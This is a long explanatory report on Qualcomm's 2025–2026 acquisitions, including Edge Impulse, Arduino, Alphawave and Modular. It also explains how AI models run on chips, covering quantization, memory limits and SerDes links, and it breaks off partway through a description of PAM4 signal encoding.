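# Qualcomm's 2025–2026 acquisitions and the place of Modular among them

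## Qualcomm's business and the parts of an AI computing system

Qualcomm is an American chip company based in San Diego. It supplies processors and modems (the parts that connect to the mobile network) for a large share of the world's smartphones, and it charges phone makers to use its wireless patents. In 2025 and 2026 it bought a series of smaller companies and signed supply agreements in order to sell computing for artificial intelligence (AI) on every scale, from cameras and factory machines up to data centers, which are buildings full of servers that do computing for many users over a network. The largest of these purchases was Modular, whose software runs AI models on many kinds of chip. Qualcomm agreed to buy it in June 2026 and completed the purchase in July.

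### Chips and patent licenses

Nearly all of Qualcomm's revenue comes from two businesses. The chip business, QCT, sells processors, modems and their system software. Its customers make phones, cars and products that Qualcomm calls "IoT" (internet of things), which include PCs, smart glasses, wifi equipment, industrial machines and robots. The licensing business, QTL, licenses patents that manufacturers need to make equipment that follows the wireless standards, so it can earn money even on phones that use another company's chips.

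Qualcomm's licensing business is much smaller than its chip business but has a higher profit margin. In the June 2026 quarter, Qualcomm (2026) reported $1.3 billion of revenue from licensing and $8.5 billion from chips. Profit before tax was 69% of licensing revenue and 26% of chip revenue, so licensing supplied more than a quarter of the two businesses' combined profit.

According to Qualcomm's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, the company's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in September. Fiscal 2026 closed on 27 September 2026 with revenue of $43.1 billion, down from the $44.3 billion that Qualcomm (2025) reported for the year before. A Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026), gives the breakdown:

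| | Fiscal 2026 | Change on year | September quarter | Change on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chips | $24.1 billion | −13% | $5.1 billion | −26% |
| Car chips | $6.0 billion | +52% | $2.0 billion | +89% |
| IoT chips | $7.1 billion | +8% | $1.9 billion | +4% |
| Patent licenses | $5.6 billion | flat | $1.3 billion | −7% |
| Whole company | $43.1 billion | −3% | $10.3 billion | −8% |

Phone chips made up 56% of Qualcomm's revenue, but the company depends on phones for more than that share because its license income also rises and falls with the number of 4G and 5G devices that manufacturers sell. Phone chips and licensing together made up about 69% of revenue.

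Qualcomm's net profit rose 146% to $13.6 billion in fiscal 2026, mostly because of tax accounting. The company took a $5.7 billion tax charge in fiscal 2025 and reversed it the following year. Adjusted profit, which excludes such items, fell 15% to $11.3 billion.

### Why phone revenue fell

Qualcomm's phone-chip revenue was $7.8 billion in the December 2025 quarter, 3% more than a year earlier, according to Converge Digest's *Qualcomm completes Alphawave Semi deal expands data center ambitions*. But Qualcomm was already warning of a memory-chip shortage, which it linked to AI data centers. Phone-chip revenue was down 20% by the June quarter and 26% by the September quarter.

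Phones need memory as well as processors, and the builders of AI data centers were competing for the same memory. Wheatley (2026) explains in *The chips are down* that memory and other components became more expensive, so phone makers raised their prices and people bought fewer phones. Qualcomm acknowledged in its annual filing, summarized in EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026), that some large customers also cut their production plans and reduced their stocks of parts. When customers reduce their stocks, a supplier's sales fall faster than sales of the finished phones, so Qualcomm may recover part of the 26% drop in handset revenue when they restock.

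Qualcomm can wait out the memory shortage, but it probably won't regain the sales it loses as Apple switches to its own modems. Apple already uses them in some of its phones, and Qualcomm expects it to rely mainly on them in future. The filing lists this as a significant risk to chip sales and cash flow. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the decline came from the memory shortage and how much from Apple.

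Growth in cars and connected devices (IoT) did not offset the decline in phone chips. Judging by the percentages for the September quarter, phone-chip revenue fell by about $1.8 billion from a year earlier, while car revenue rose by roughly $0.9 billion and IoT revenue by less than $0.1 billion. Spending on AI data centers was squeezing Qualcomm's main market while the company had very little to sell to those data centers' buyers.

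### The targets for fiscal 2029

Qualcomm had been trying to broaden its business for years before the shortage. In November 2024 it told investors that revenue from outside phone chips would reach $22 billion by fiscal 2029, with $8 billion from cars and $14 billion from IoT. It set no target for data centers. On 24 June 2026, the day it announced the Modular purchase, Qualcomm (2026) raised the total to $40 billion. It raised the car target to $10 billion and the IoT target to "more than" $14 billion, and set a target of more than $15 billion for data centers, where it now sells under a new brand, Dragonfly. Data centers account for more than four-fifths of the increase, though the company's sales in that market were still small.

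The older, non-data-center part of the plan looks reachable, though IoT is more likely to fall short than cars. Together they brought in $13.1 billion in fiscal 2026. Reaching $24 billion in three years would take growth of about 22% a year, slightly less than their combined growth in fiscal 2026. But most of that growth came from cars. The car business grew 52% and now needs about 19% a year, while IoT grew 8% and needs about 25% a year.

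Qualcomm also expects phones to shrink to about one third of chip revenue. If $40 billion is the other two thirds, phone chips would bring in around $20 billion in fiscal 2029, $4 billion less than in fiscal 2026. Yet in slides that its finance chief, Akash Palkhiwala, presented the same day, Qualcomm (2026) assumed that revenue from Android phones would grow by about 5% a year. The two figures are consistent only if other phone revenue, presumably from Apple, falls steeply. The new businesses would therefore have to offset the drop in phone revenue before total chip revenue could grow.

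GSMA Intelligence's *Qualcomm Investor Day 2026* describes Qualcomm's goal as an equal split of revenue among phones, cars with IoT, and data centers, but the dollar targets work out to roughly 33%, 40% and 25%, respectively. GSMA Intelligence put phones at about 72% of chip revenue at the end of 2025.

Qualcomm's fiscal 2027 results will be an early check on all this. The company has told investors to expect $5 billion in data center revenue that year and growth of more than 60% in total non-phone revenue, and it repeated both figures in November 2026.

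### What it takes to run an AI model

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for combining them with the user's input. Training is the long computation that finds good values for the weights. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, and it is Qualcomm's main target. It can happen in a data center or at the edge, meaning on or near the device in use, such as a phone, a car or a camera. Either way, the customer needs several layers of equipment and software, and a weak layer can waste the money spent on the others.

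The first layer is an ordinary processor, the CPU. It starts the program, takes in the user's request, prepares the data and passes the heavy arithmetic to other chips. Each CPU carries out a fixed set of basic commands, called its instruction set. Arm, a British company, charges a fee to license the instruction set that nearly all phones use, while RISC-V is an open standard that any chip designer may adopt.

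Most of the arithmetic in a model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, which a CPU does slowly. An accelerator is a chip that does this work faster or with less power. The dominant accelerator in data centers is the GPU, a highly parallel processor first developed for graphics. Phones and PCs have a smaller, low-power accelerator called an NPU. A customer with enough work of one type can also order custom silicon (an ASIC), a chip designed only for that work. The usual buyers are hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

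Memory often sets the speed of the whole system. A language model produces its answer in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and in the simplest designs the accelerator has to read every weight from memory for each new token. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each fills 70 gigabytes, several times the memory of a good phone. If the memory delivers 3,500 gigabytes a second, reading all the weights takes a fiftieth of a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the accelerator can multiply. Operators get more tokens from each reading of the weights by answering many users in the same pass.

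When a model is too big for one accelerator or runs too slowly on it, engineers spread it over several, which must then exchange partial results many times for each token. If the links between the chips are slow, expensive accelerators sit idle until the data arrives, so the links count as a separate layer of the system. Each end of a fast link has a SerDes, a circuit that converts the parallel data inside a chip into a fast serial signal for a wire or fiber, and converts incoming signals back into parallel data.

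All of this hardware needs software to run a model. The basic unit of that software is the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation of the model, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for that chip, and it may also merge several operations into one so that the chip moves data to and from memory less often. Other software loads the model, divides the memory among users and groups requests to run together.

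Developer tools are at the top. People use them to write, test and improve their programs. For data centers, these tools include programming languages, libraries, and profilers that measure how long each part of a program takes to run. A maker of small devices may instead need a cheap circuit board to experiment on, or a service that trains a tiny model on a few hours of sensor recordings.

Qualcomm has designed phone chips for many years, and these put the CPU, GPU and NPU on one piece of silicon. A data center spreads the same functions over thousands of separate chips, often from different suppliers. Qualcomm's experience with phones therefore helps with processors and accelerators, but it helps little with the links between server racks or the software that data-center customers already use.

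### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

Most of those customers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its own GPUs. CUDA includes an extension of the C++ programming language, a compiler, a large collection of tuned kernels, and debugging and profiling tools. Nvidia released it in 2007, and researchers have written and tuned AI code for it ever since. ANI's *Qualcomm Acquires AI Software Firm Modular for $4B* (2026) describes CUDA as the dominant force in the AI software segment that Qualcomm was entering with the acquisition.

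Customers stay with CUDA partly because code written directly for it must be translated to run on other makers' chips, but the loss of speed is a bigger obstacle to switching. A good matrix kernel splits its matrices into blocks that just fit in the GPU's fastest memory, and times each transfer so that the next block arrives as the GPU finishes the previous one. The right block size and timing differ from chip to chip, so a program moved to new hardware may give correct answers but run at half the speed until one of the few specialists who can do this work retunes it.

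Suppose a hypothetical rival's chip has the same theoretical speed as Nvidia's and costs 30% less, but its kernels reach only 40% of that speed while Nvidia's reach 70%. The rival's chip cost per answer is then about 22% higher than Nvidia's.

This hold has limits. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a programming framework that handles the chip-specific details, and never touch CUDA directly. Inference also uses a narrower range of operations than research and training do, so moving it to another chip takes less rewriting. Google has run its own accelerators without CUDA for about a decade. A hyperscaler can pay a team to write kernels for a new chip because it will spread the cost over an enormous number of machines. Companies with a few dozen servers can't spread the cost that way, and they have the most to gain from software that does the job. Modular sells this kind of software, which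 lets developers run AI on different hardware without rewriting their code for each chip, according to Evertiq's *Qualcomm acquires AI software company Modular* (2026).

### The purchases by date and layer

Qualcomm's finance chief said the company had made more than 35 acquisitions over the last five fiscal years to speed up growth in its newer businesses and to bring in technology and teams. The two biggest of 2025 and 2026 provide technology that Qualcomm's phone experience had not. Alphawave makes fast data links and custom silicon, and Modular makes the software that maps AI models onto chips. Qualcomm recorded the price and completion date of both deals in its quarterly filing for June 2026.

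Qualcomm continued to make acquisition deals after Modular. In September 2026, Evertiq's *Qualcomm to acquire PickNik to advance open robotics ecosystem* (2026) reported a deal to buy PickNik, which maintains MoveIt, a widely used open-source program for planning the movements of robot arms. Qualcomm said MoveIt would stay open-source and work more smoothly with Dragonwing, its line of robotics hardware. The deal was still subject to the usual closing conditions.

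Qualcomm announced most of the smaller purchases without a price, and some without a completion date; a dash marks these gaps.

| Target | Agreed or announced | Completed | Price, if disclosed | Layer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autotalks | May 2023 | June 2025 | — | Radio chips for links between vehicles |
| Edge Impulse | March 2025 | — | — | Developer tools for edge AI |
| MovianAI | April 2025 | April 2025 | — | AI models and a research team |
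| Alphawave | June 2025 | 18 December 2025 | $2.3 billion | Links between chips; custom silicon |
| Arduino | October 2025 | — | — | Developer boards and tools |
| Ventana | December 2025 | December 2025 | — | CPU designs (RISC-V) |
| Augentix | By January 2026 | — | — | Processors for cameras |
| Modular | 24 June 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Nearly $4 billion when agreed, about $3.1 billion at completion | Software that maps models onto chips; developer tools |
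| PickNik | September 2026 | Pending at announcement | — | Developer tools for robots |

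## Purchases for edge devices: Edge Impulse, Arduino, Augentix, Autotalks and MovianAI

Qualcomm's phone business depends on a few very large customers. In the nine months to June 2026, two customers, almost certainly phone makers, accounted for 24% and 20% of Qualcomm's total revenue, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Customers of that size employ engineers who can build a product around a new processor. The market for cameras, factory machines and robots instead consists of thousands of companies that each want a few hundred or a few thousand chips. Many of these companies have no AI specialists, and Qualcomm can't send its own engineers to all of them.

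Qualcomm already sold Dragonwing processors for edge devices. It lacked a cheap, popular board for trying them, and simple tools for building a model and maintaining it once the product was in use. In January 2026 Qualcomm (2026) named five purchases that had expanded its range for connected devices: Edge Impulse, Arduino, Foundries.io, Augentix and the lesser-known FocusAI. It declared the expansion "complete", but agreed to buy the robotics company PickNik eight months later. The list did not include Autotalks, which serves the car business, or MovianAI, a research team.

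### Edge Impulse and the making of a small model

Qualcomm announced in March 2025, at the Embedded World trade fair in Germany, that it had agreed to buy Edge Impulse (Qualcomm, 2025). Edge Impulse is a San Jose, California company whose online platform lets developers build AI models for small devices with little or no programming. More than 170,000 developers used it at the time. The companies did not disclose the price. Edge Impulse had raised $54 million from investors (SiliconANGLE, *Qualcomm acquires edge AI development startup Edge Impulse*, 2025) and was valued at $234 million in a 2021 funding round (Gülen, *Qualcomm bets big on AI with Edge Impulse acquisition*, 2025). Technology valuations were very high in 2021, so that valuation is a poor guide to what Qualcomm paid four years later.

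Qualcomm already ran AI Hub, a service that tunes existing models for Qualcomm chips. A water pump manufacturer may know how a failing pump sounds, but it has no model to tune and would first need to build one. ABI Research's *Edge Impulse Acquisition Offers Qualcomm Significant Opportunities* describes the purchase as a way to add the missing steps to AI Hub and bring Edge Impulse's developers closer to Dragonwing, a processor brand Qualcomm had launched two weeks earlier.

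*On the Edge Impulse Acquisition by Qualcomm* (Ford, 2025) outlines those steps, which run from data collection through training and optimization to deployment. Suppose the pump maker wants a sensor that warns when a bearing starts to wear out. Its engineers attach vibration sensors to several pumps, some healthy and some worn, and record the movement 1,000 times a second in three directions. They label each recording with the pump's condition. Gathering these labeled recordings is often the slowest part of the job, because worn bearings are rare and the model can learn only from the faults in its data.

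The software then cuts the recordings into short windows. A two-second window holds 2,000 readings in each of three directions, or 6,000 numbers, which is a lot for a tiny chip to process. The next step, feature extraction, reduces them to a smaller set that keeps the useful information. For vibration, the usual method is a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the pump shakes at each frequency. A worn bearing adds vibration at particular frequencies, so the engineers might keep the strength in 32 frequency bands for each direction, or 96 numbers in all.

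A small neural network can learn from these features. With 96 inputs, two inner layers of 64 and 32 units, and three outputs (healthy, worn, unbalanced), the network has 8,387 numbers to adjust in training. Without feature extraction, connecting the 6,000 raw readings to the first layer would alone take 384,000 weights. The engineers should test the model on pumps that are not in the training data. If recordings of one pump appear in both sets, the model may simply recognize that pump and score better in the test than it would in a real factory.

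### Shrinking the model to fit the chip

Training software normally stores each weight as a 32-bit (four-byte) number. The pump model would need only about 34 kilobytes in that form, but image models are larger. A model that spots people in small camera pictures might have 250,000 weights, which take up 1 megabyte at 32 bits each, or 250 kilobytes at 8 bits each. Only the 8-bit version fits on a cheap chip with 512 kilobytes of storage for the model and all the chip's other software.

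The conversion, called quantization, replaces each weight with a whole number from −127 to 127. If the weights in one layer of the model lie between −0.635 and 0.635, the software divides that range into steps of 0.005. A weight of 0.2173 is 43.46 steps from zero, so the software stores 43, and the chip treats the weight as 0.215. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.0025. The chip has a quarter as much data to read from memory, and it can multiply small whole numbers with less energy than 32-bit fractions.

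A single unusually large weight can spoil this. If one weight in the layer were 6.35, the steps would have to be ten times wider to cover the range, and 0.2173 would become 0.20, an error of 8%. To limit this, engineers often give each group of weights its own step size. If the model still loses too much accuracy, they can simulate the rounding during training so that the model learns weights that tolerate it. Either way, they have to test the shrunken model again because its weights differ slightly from those they trained.

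The same method lets larger devices run language models. The Dragonwing Q-8750, a processor that Qualcomm introduced in January 2026 for drones and camera systems, can calculate with 4-, 8- and 16-bit whole numbers, and Qualcomm rates it for language models of up to 11 billion weights. That many weights would fill 44 gigabytes at 32 bits each but fill only 5.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a well-equipped device can hold. However, a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the rounding is much coarser.

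To deploy the pump model, the developer exports it with the feature-extraction code and builds both into the device's program. The device has to calculate the 96 numbers exactly as the training software did, or the model will receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. The sensor can then send a short warning when something changes. Sending the raw readings to a data center instead would take more than 500 megabytes per pump per day, at two bytes per reading.

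### What Qualcomm has done with Edge Impulse

When Qualcomm announced the deal, it said Edge Impulse's platform already supported two Dragonwing processors and would support more. It also said the connection to AI Hub could make models run up to four times as fast. That figure is a maximum given by the company selling the chips, and a typical developer should expect a smaller speedup.

By January 2026 Qualcomm had built Edge Impulse into its AI On-Prem Appliance, an on-site machine that can run without an internet connection. The appliance can label data, generate synthetic training examples, train small models and run models of up to 120 billion parameters. A factory or hospital that is not allowed to send its recordings to an outside data center can do all of this on site. The appliance is a more definite result than the promise of faster models, because it gives Qualcomm a product to sell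 to customers whom Edge Impulse's online service could not reach.

Edge Impulse also works with other companies' chips, and Qualcomm promised to keep supporting its existing partners. Qualcomm has a good reason to keep this promise, because developers who have already chosen another company's chip would leave a platform that stopped supporting it, and Qualcomm would lose the audience it paid for. But the purchase only helps chip sales if some of those developers move to Dragonwing, so Qualcomm will always be tempted to give its own processors the newest features first. It later made a similar promise about Modular, where much more money is at stake.

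### Foundries.io and devices already in use

A model often needs correcting after the product has shipped. The pump maker may discover a fault that its model misses, or a security hole in the device's operating system, after 10,000 sensors have reached customers. Foundries.io, which Qualcomm bought in 2024, has a product for this stage. Control Design's *Qualcomm Technologies adds Arduino's open-source hardware and software* (2025) describes the Foundries.io product as a Linux-based platform for DevOps, which combines developing software and keeping it running.

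In a typical system of this type, the manufacturer digitally signs each new version of the device's software. Each device downloads the update, checks the signature and installs the new version beside the old one. If the new version fails to start, the device goes back to the old one. Without that last step, one bad update could disable thousands of machines, and a technician would have to visit each one. The method suits devices powerful enough to run Linux, so it doesn't cover the smallest sensors that developers program with Edge Impulse.

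NAND Research's *Qualcomm acquires Arduino* (2025) treats Foundries.io, Edge Impulse and Arduino as parts of a single strategy to cover the whole development of a connected device. Arduino covers the first stage, when someone buys a board to try out an idea.

### Arduino and the UNO Q

Qualcomm (2025) announced on 7 October 2025 that it had agreed to buy Arduino, an Italian company whose small circuit boards have introduced many students and hobbyists to electronics. The boards cost less than $100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm acquires miniature computer maker Arduino* (2025), and users can extend them with add-on boards called shields, which carry parts such as a GPS receiver or temperature sensors. Arduino publishes much of its software and many of its board designs under open-source licenses, so anyone may study, copy and change them.

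Qualcomm said Arduino had more than 33 million active users, nearly 200 times the number of developers on Edge Impulse. Many Arduino users are students or hobbyists who will never order chips in volume, while Edge Impulse mostly attracts people with a device to build. Arduino's users could still be valuable to Qualcomm, because engineers tend to choose parts they already know, and very few people had learned electronics on a Qualcomm chip before the deal.

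Arduino introduced the UNO Q, its first board with a Qualcomm processor, on the day of the announcement. The board has two processors. According to IBS Electronics' *Qualcomm Reveals Plan to Acquire Arduino* (2025), they are Qualcomm's Dragonwing QRB2210, which has four CPU cores and a GPU, and the STM32U585, a microcontroller from the European chip company STMicroelectronics. A microcontroller is a simple chip that combines a processor and memory and usually runs a single program.

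The board needs both chips because they suit different tasks. The Qualcomm chip runs Linux, so it can handle a camera, a network connection and an AI model at once. But Linux switches among many programs, and a program may wait a few thousandths of a second, sometimes much longer, to run. The microcontroller can respond on a precise schedule because it has little else to do. In a small robot, the Qualcomm chip could recognize a person in the camera picture while the microcontroller drives the motors and stops them when a bumper switch closes, even if Linux is busy or has crashed.

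Arduino also released App Lab, a program for writing code for both processors and adding AI models from Edge Impulse, for example to detect people or recognize a spoken word. *Qualcomm's buying Arduino* (Geerling, 2025) compares the more capable UNO Q, which started at $45, with the earlier UNO R4 WiFi, which cost $27. The older board is enough for someone who only wants to switch on a light when a room gets dark.

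Qualcomm and Arduino did not disclose a price, and the sale depended on regulatory approval. The closing date is unclear. In November 2025 the law firm Sidley (2025) announced that it had represented Qualcomm in the acquisition, and in January 2026 Qualcomm listed Arduino among its purchases. By August 2026 ケータイ Watch's *Arduino、最大40TOPSの開発ボード「VENTUNO Q」予約受付開始* (2026) was describing Arduino as a subsidiary of Qualcomm Technologies.

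Apart from Alphawave, Qualcomm bought seven businesses in the nine months to June 2026 for a total of $1.1 billion, according to its quarterly filing. The filing doesn't name them, but Arduino and the camera-chip maker Augentix were probably among the seven. If so, the two together cost less than $1.1 billion, and probably much less.

Qualcomm promised that Arduino would keep its own brand, tools and mission, and would continue to support chips from several manufacturers. The STMicroelectronics microcontroller on the UNO Q is weak evidence that Qualcomm is keeping its promise about other manufacturers' chips, because the board's Dragonwing processor could not have done the microcontroller's job. A new Arduino board that runs Linux on a competitor's processor would be stronger evidence.

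### The dispute over Arduino's terms of service

In November 2025, six weeks after the announcement, Arduino published new terms of service and a new privacy policy. Adafruit, an American maker of hobbyist electronics, objected publicly. It's FOSS's *Enshittification of Arduino Begins?* summarized the main complaints as a perpetual license over users' content, a ban on reverse-engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) and widespread data collection. Adafruit had a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells competing boards, but anyone could check its complaints against the published text.

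Arduino (2025) responded to critics on 21 November, saying that the purchase had not changed how it handled user data or applied its open-source principles, and that the new terms were meant to add clarity and comply with the law. It said the ban on reverse-engineering applied only to its online cloud applications. "Anything that was open, stays open," the company wrote. Halfacree, in *Arduino Clarifies Terms and Conditions Following Backlash*, reported Arduino's view that the critics had misunderstood what the changes covered.

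Arduino's position on reverse-engineering is the stronger one, but its clause is badly written. Arduino's *Terms and Conditions* bar users from reverse-engineering "the Platform" unless Arduino or an applicable license allows it. Open-source licenses do allow it, so the exception protects people who study Arduino's open software. But the definition of the platform also includes the main website, the forum and the documentation, and even mentions developing the "open source ecosystem", so it covers much more than cloud applications. Arduino could have settled the matter by putting the explanation from its reply in the clause.

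Concern about the content license is harder to dismiss. Users still own what they publish, as Arduino replied, but they also give Arduino a permanent right to use, change and pass on that material. The clause first links this right to running the platform, then lets Arduino exercise it "using any means and for any purpose". Many websites have similar terms, because a forum can't display a post without some license from its author. But a permanent right to use a project for any purpose goes well beyond that need, and it may worry a small company that posts its code on the forum for help.

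Adafruit's founder, Limor Fried, also objected to new rules on what people may do with Arduino's AI features. The terms exclude, for example, military use and several kinds of profiling and deception. In the DEV Community post *Adafruit: Arduino's Rules are 'Incompatible with Open Source'*, Fried said such restrictions "effectively override the freedoms the license is supposed to guarantee." Open-source licenses let people use software for any purpose, including purposes that its makers dislike. Arduino answered that the AI features are optional. That works for a cloud service, where a provider can reasonably set conditions, but less well if an AI feature includes open-source code, because the user then receives two contradictory sets of rules. Arduino also reserved the right to monitor accounts and AI use to check that people follow its rules.

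Another clause got less attention but has a clearer connection to Qualcomm. Users may not use the platform to find evidence for a patent claim against Arduino or its suppliers, customers or affiliates. Affiliates include any company that controls Arduino, so the clause also protects Qualcomm. It makes little difference to a student, but a business with its own patents might hesitate to let its engineers use the service. Arduino did not mention the clause in its reply. All of the disputed clauses were still in the terms in July 2026.

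The UNO Q's design files give a more practical reason for concern. Arduino released the board's circuit diagram and manufacturing files under an open license. It had also released the editable design files for earlier boards such as the original UNO, but had not done so for the UNO Q when Weinberg (2025) checked in October 2025. Another company can use the manufacturing files to reproduce the board, but an engineer who wants to add a connector has to redraw much of the design first.

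### From a trial board to a product

In March 2026 Qualcomm (2026) announced a more powerful board, the Arduino VENTUNO Q, which uses a Dragonwing IQ8 processor. It went on sale in August at $299. Its NPU can carry out up to 40 trillion operations a second, and a separate STMicroelectronics microcontroller again handles the precise timing. The board has 16 gigabytes of memory, which a language model with 8 billion weights would fill at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the model needs only 4 gigabytes, which leaves room for the camera software and other programs.

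The board sold out twice, according to Arduino's *A letter to our community* (2026), which does not give the number of boards. On 19 October Arduino raised the price by a third, to $399, and blamed the rising cost of components, especially memory. The memory shortage that reduced Qualcomm's phone sales was now affecting one of the products that should make the company less dependent on phones.

Board sales alone won't add much to Qualcomm's revenue. Its target for connected devices requires about $7 billion more annual revenue by fiscal 2029 than in fiscal 2026. To earn that from boards priced at $399, Qualcomm would have to sell more than 17 million a year, about one for every two Arduino users. The boards can matter to Qualcomm only if people who experiment with them later order its chips for products they mass-produce.

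Many projects fail to make that move. A hobby board has connectors that a finished product doesn't need, and its maker may not guarantee supply for the ten years that a factory machine stays in production. Arduino addresses this with a program called Works with Arduino. The launch announcement, WebWire's *Arduino VENTUNO Q is Here*, names SECO and Toradex as partners that will soon offer the same type of Dragonwing processor on production-grade modules. A module is a small circuit board that holds the processor and memory, and a manufacturer plugs it into a simpler board of its own. The developer can then keep most of the software from the prototype.

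It is too early to tell how many will do so, because a company that bought a VENTUNO Q in August 2026 would need months or years to design, certify and manufacture a product around it.

### Augentix and cheaper cameras

The Q-8750 can take pictures from 12 cameras at once, far more than a doorbell or home security camera needs. Makers of such products want a cheap chip that runs for a long time on a battery. The Taiwanese company Augentix specializes in these chips. Qualcomm announced in New Delhi on 9 December 2025 that it had completed its purchase of Augentix (Sharma, 2025, *Qualcomm acquires Augentix to boost smart surveillance and Edge AI in India*).

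The central part of a camera chip is the image signal processor. The camera's sensor records only one color at each point, with a lot of random noise. The image signal processor fills in the missing colors, reduces the noise and balances bright and dark areas, and another part of the chip compresses the video. The chip does this for every frame, so an inefficient design drains the battery even when nobody is at the door. Poor image processing can also blur a face so much that an AI model can't recognize it.

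Augentix's chips now appear in Qualcomm's camera catalog as a "legacy product portfolio". The label suggests that Qualcomm will keep selling them for a while and use the technology in its own later chips. Qualcomm also wants a wider choice of cameras for its Insight Platform, a paid service that lets security staff search video by asking questions in ordinary language. Customers can keep their older cameras by connecting them to a separate box that does the AI processing.

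In March, Qualcomm (2026) described its longer-term aim as a common platform that lets a company build an AI feature once and use it on all its cameras. This will be difficult because the chips vary so widely. A model for the Q-8750 may be hundreds of times too large for a battery-powered camera, and shrinking its weights from 32 bits to 8 makes it only four times smaller. The developer would probably have to train a separate small model for the cheap cameras, and Edge Impulse could help with that.

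### Autotalks and radio links between vehicles

Autotalks, an Israeli company founded in 2008, makes radio chips for V2X ("vehicle to everything"), which lets vehicles communicate directly with each other and with equipment such as traffic lights. A car with V2X broadcasts its position, speed and direction about ten times a second. Other cars can then warn their drivers about a vehicle that a building hides from cameras and radar. The chips do not run AI models, but they can supply information to an automated driving system that does.

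Qualcomm agreed to buy Autotalks in May 2023, gave up in March 2024, and completed the purchase on its second attempt in June 2025. Regulators in the EU, the UK and the US had examined the first deal closely (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Qualcomm completes Autotalks acquisition a year after global antitrust scrutiny*). Qualcomm already made V2X chips, so the purchase would remove a competitor from a market with few suppliers. The other edge purchases mainly added things Qualcomm lacked, and competition was less of a concern.

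Autotalks gave Qualcomm wider coverage of the two competing radio standards. DSRC developed from wifi and C-V2X from mobile networks, and a radio that uses only one can't decode signals from the other. China and the US have favored C-V2X, but some European cars use DSRC. Qualcomm's strength was in mobile networks, and Autotalks supports both standards, according to *Qualcomm Technologies acquires Autotalks* (Hill, 2025). A carmaker that sells in several regions can therefore buy radios for both standards from one supplier.

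Autotalks' chips were already in production, so Qualcomm did not have to wait for a new design before adding them to Snapdragon Digital Chassis, its range of products for cars. It said it would keep supporting existing customers on both standards. The announcement reproduced in GSMA's *Qualcomm Acquires Autotalks to Boost V2X Deployments* also mentions roadside equipment and two-wheelers. V2X is useful only when many nearby vehicles have it, and most cars still don't, so Autotalks is unlikely to explain much of the growth in Qualcomm's car revenue in fiscal 2026.

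### MovianAI and its research team

With MovianAI, Qualcomm mainly acquired people. MovianAI was formerly the generative AI division of VinAI, a research company in the Vietnamese conglomerate Vingroup. Generative models, which produce text, images or other material, are much harder to fit on a phone than a model that classifies vibrations. Qualcomm already had AI researchers, but it needed more people who could make these models small and fast enough for its chips. VinAI's founder, Hung Bui, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined Qualcomm with the team in April 2025.

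VinAI's researchers had trained image generators to produce a picture in a single pass through the model, usually with some loss of quality or variety. A standard generator starts with random noise and improves the picture over perhaps 25 passes. If each pass takes a fifth of a second on a phone, a single-pass generator would cut the wait from five seconds to a fifth of a second. This saves much more time than converting the weights from 32 bits to 8, and a phone can use both methods together.

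Qualcomm opened an AI research center in Vietnam in June 2025. The team is hard to connect with a particular product, because improvements of this kind go into software for phones, PCs and cars that Qualcomm's other researchers also work on.

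## Alphawave: fast links between chips and chips made to order

Qualcomm had little experience with the links between chips in a data center, and none of its edge purchases helped with them. It gained that experience by buying Alphawave, a London-listed company that did business as Alphawave Semi. Alphawave had 991 employees at the end of 2024, and nine out of ten worked in research and development.

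### Why links limit AI systems

When engineers split each layer of a large model among several accelerators, each chip multiplies the user's data by its own share of the weights and gets only part of each sum. The chips must add these parts together before the next step can begin.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 70 billion one-byte weights spread over eight accelerators. Each chip holds 8.75 gigabytes of weights and can read them all in 2.5 milliseconds if its memory delivers 3,500 gigabytes a second. The model has 80 layers with two exchanges each, and every exchange covers 8,192 two-byte numbers per user. The exchanges total 2.6 megabytes for each token, or 262 megabytes if the chips serve 100 users in the same pass. With a common method of adding up the results, each chip sends about 1.75 times that amount, because it sends partial sums and then finished totals.

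A link that carries 200 gigabytes a second completes this exchange in 2.3 milliseconds, about as long as the chip takes to read its weights. At 25 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes 18 milliseconds, and the accelerators spend most of their time waiting. Faster accelerators would not help, because the exchange would take just as long.

The share of time spent on networking varies widely in real systems. Alphawave Semi's *Annual report and financial statements 2024* (2025) reproduces figures from Meta for four AI models, in which networking took up 18%, 35%, 38% and 57% of the time that data spent in the data center. Alphawave used them to argue that networking had replaced processing as the main bottleneck for AI. The figures support a weaker claim, since networking took up less than half the time in three of the four models. Even a link that took no time would make the 57% model only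 2.3 times as fast, and the 18% model 1.2 times as fast. Networking still takes enough time that a company selling complete AI systems can't ignore it.

### How a SerDes link works

The faster link in the example carries 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) a second over eight lanes, each carrying 200 gigabits a second. Every lane has a SerDes at both ends, and the data goes through five steps.

Inside a chip, data travels side by side on many fairly slow wires. A SerDes serializes this data, lining up the bits to leave on a single path. It might take in 128 bits at once, about 1.7 billion times a second. Before the data is serialized, another circuit adds check bits, which let the receiver repair errors. Ethernet, the most common networking standard, typically adds 300 check bits to every 5,140 bits. Together with a little formatting, the check bits raise the rate of each lane from 200 to 212.5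 gigabits a second.

**Encode.** The simplest signal has two voltage levels, one for 0 and one for 1. Fast links use four levels, a method known as PAM4, so that each symbol (one voltage held for a moment) carries two bits:

| Bits | Voltage level |
|---|---|
| 00 | −3 |
| 01 | −1 |
| 11 | +1 |
| 10 | +3 |

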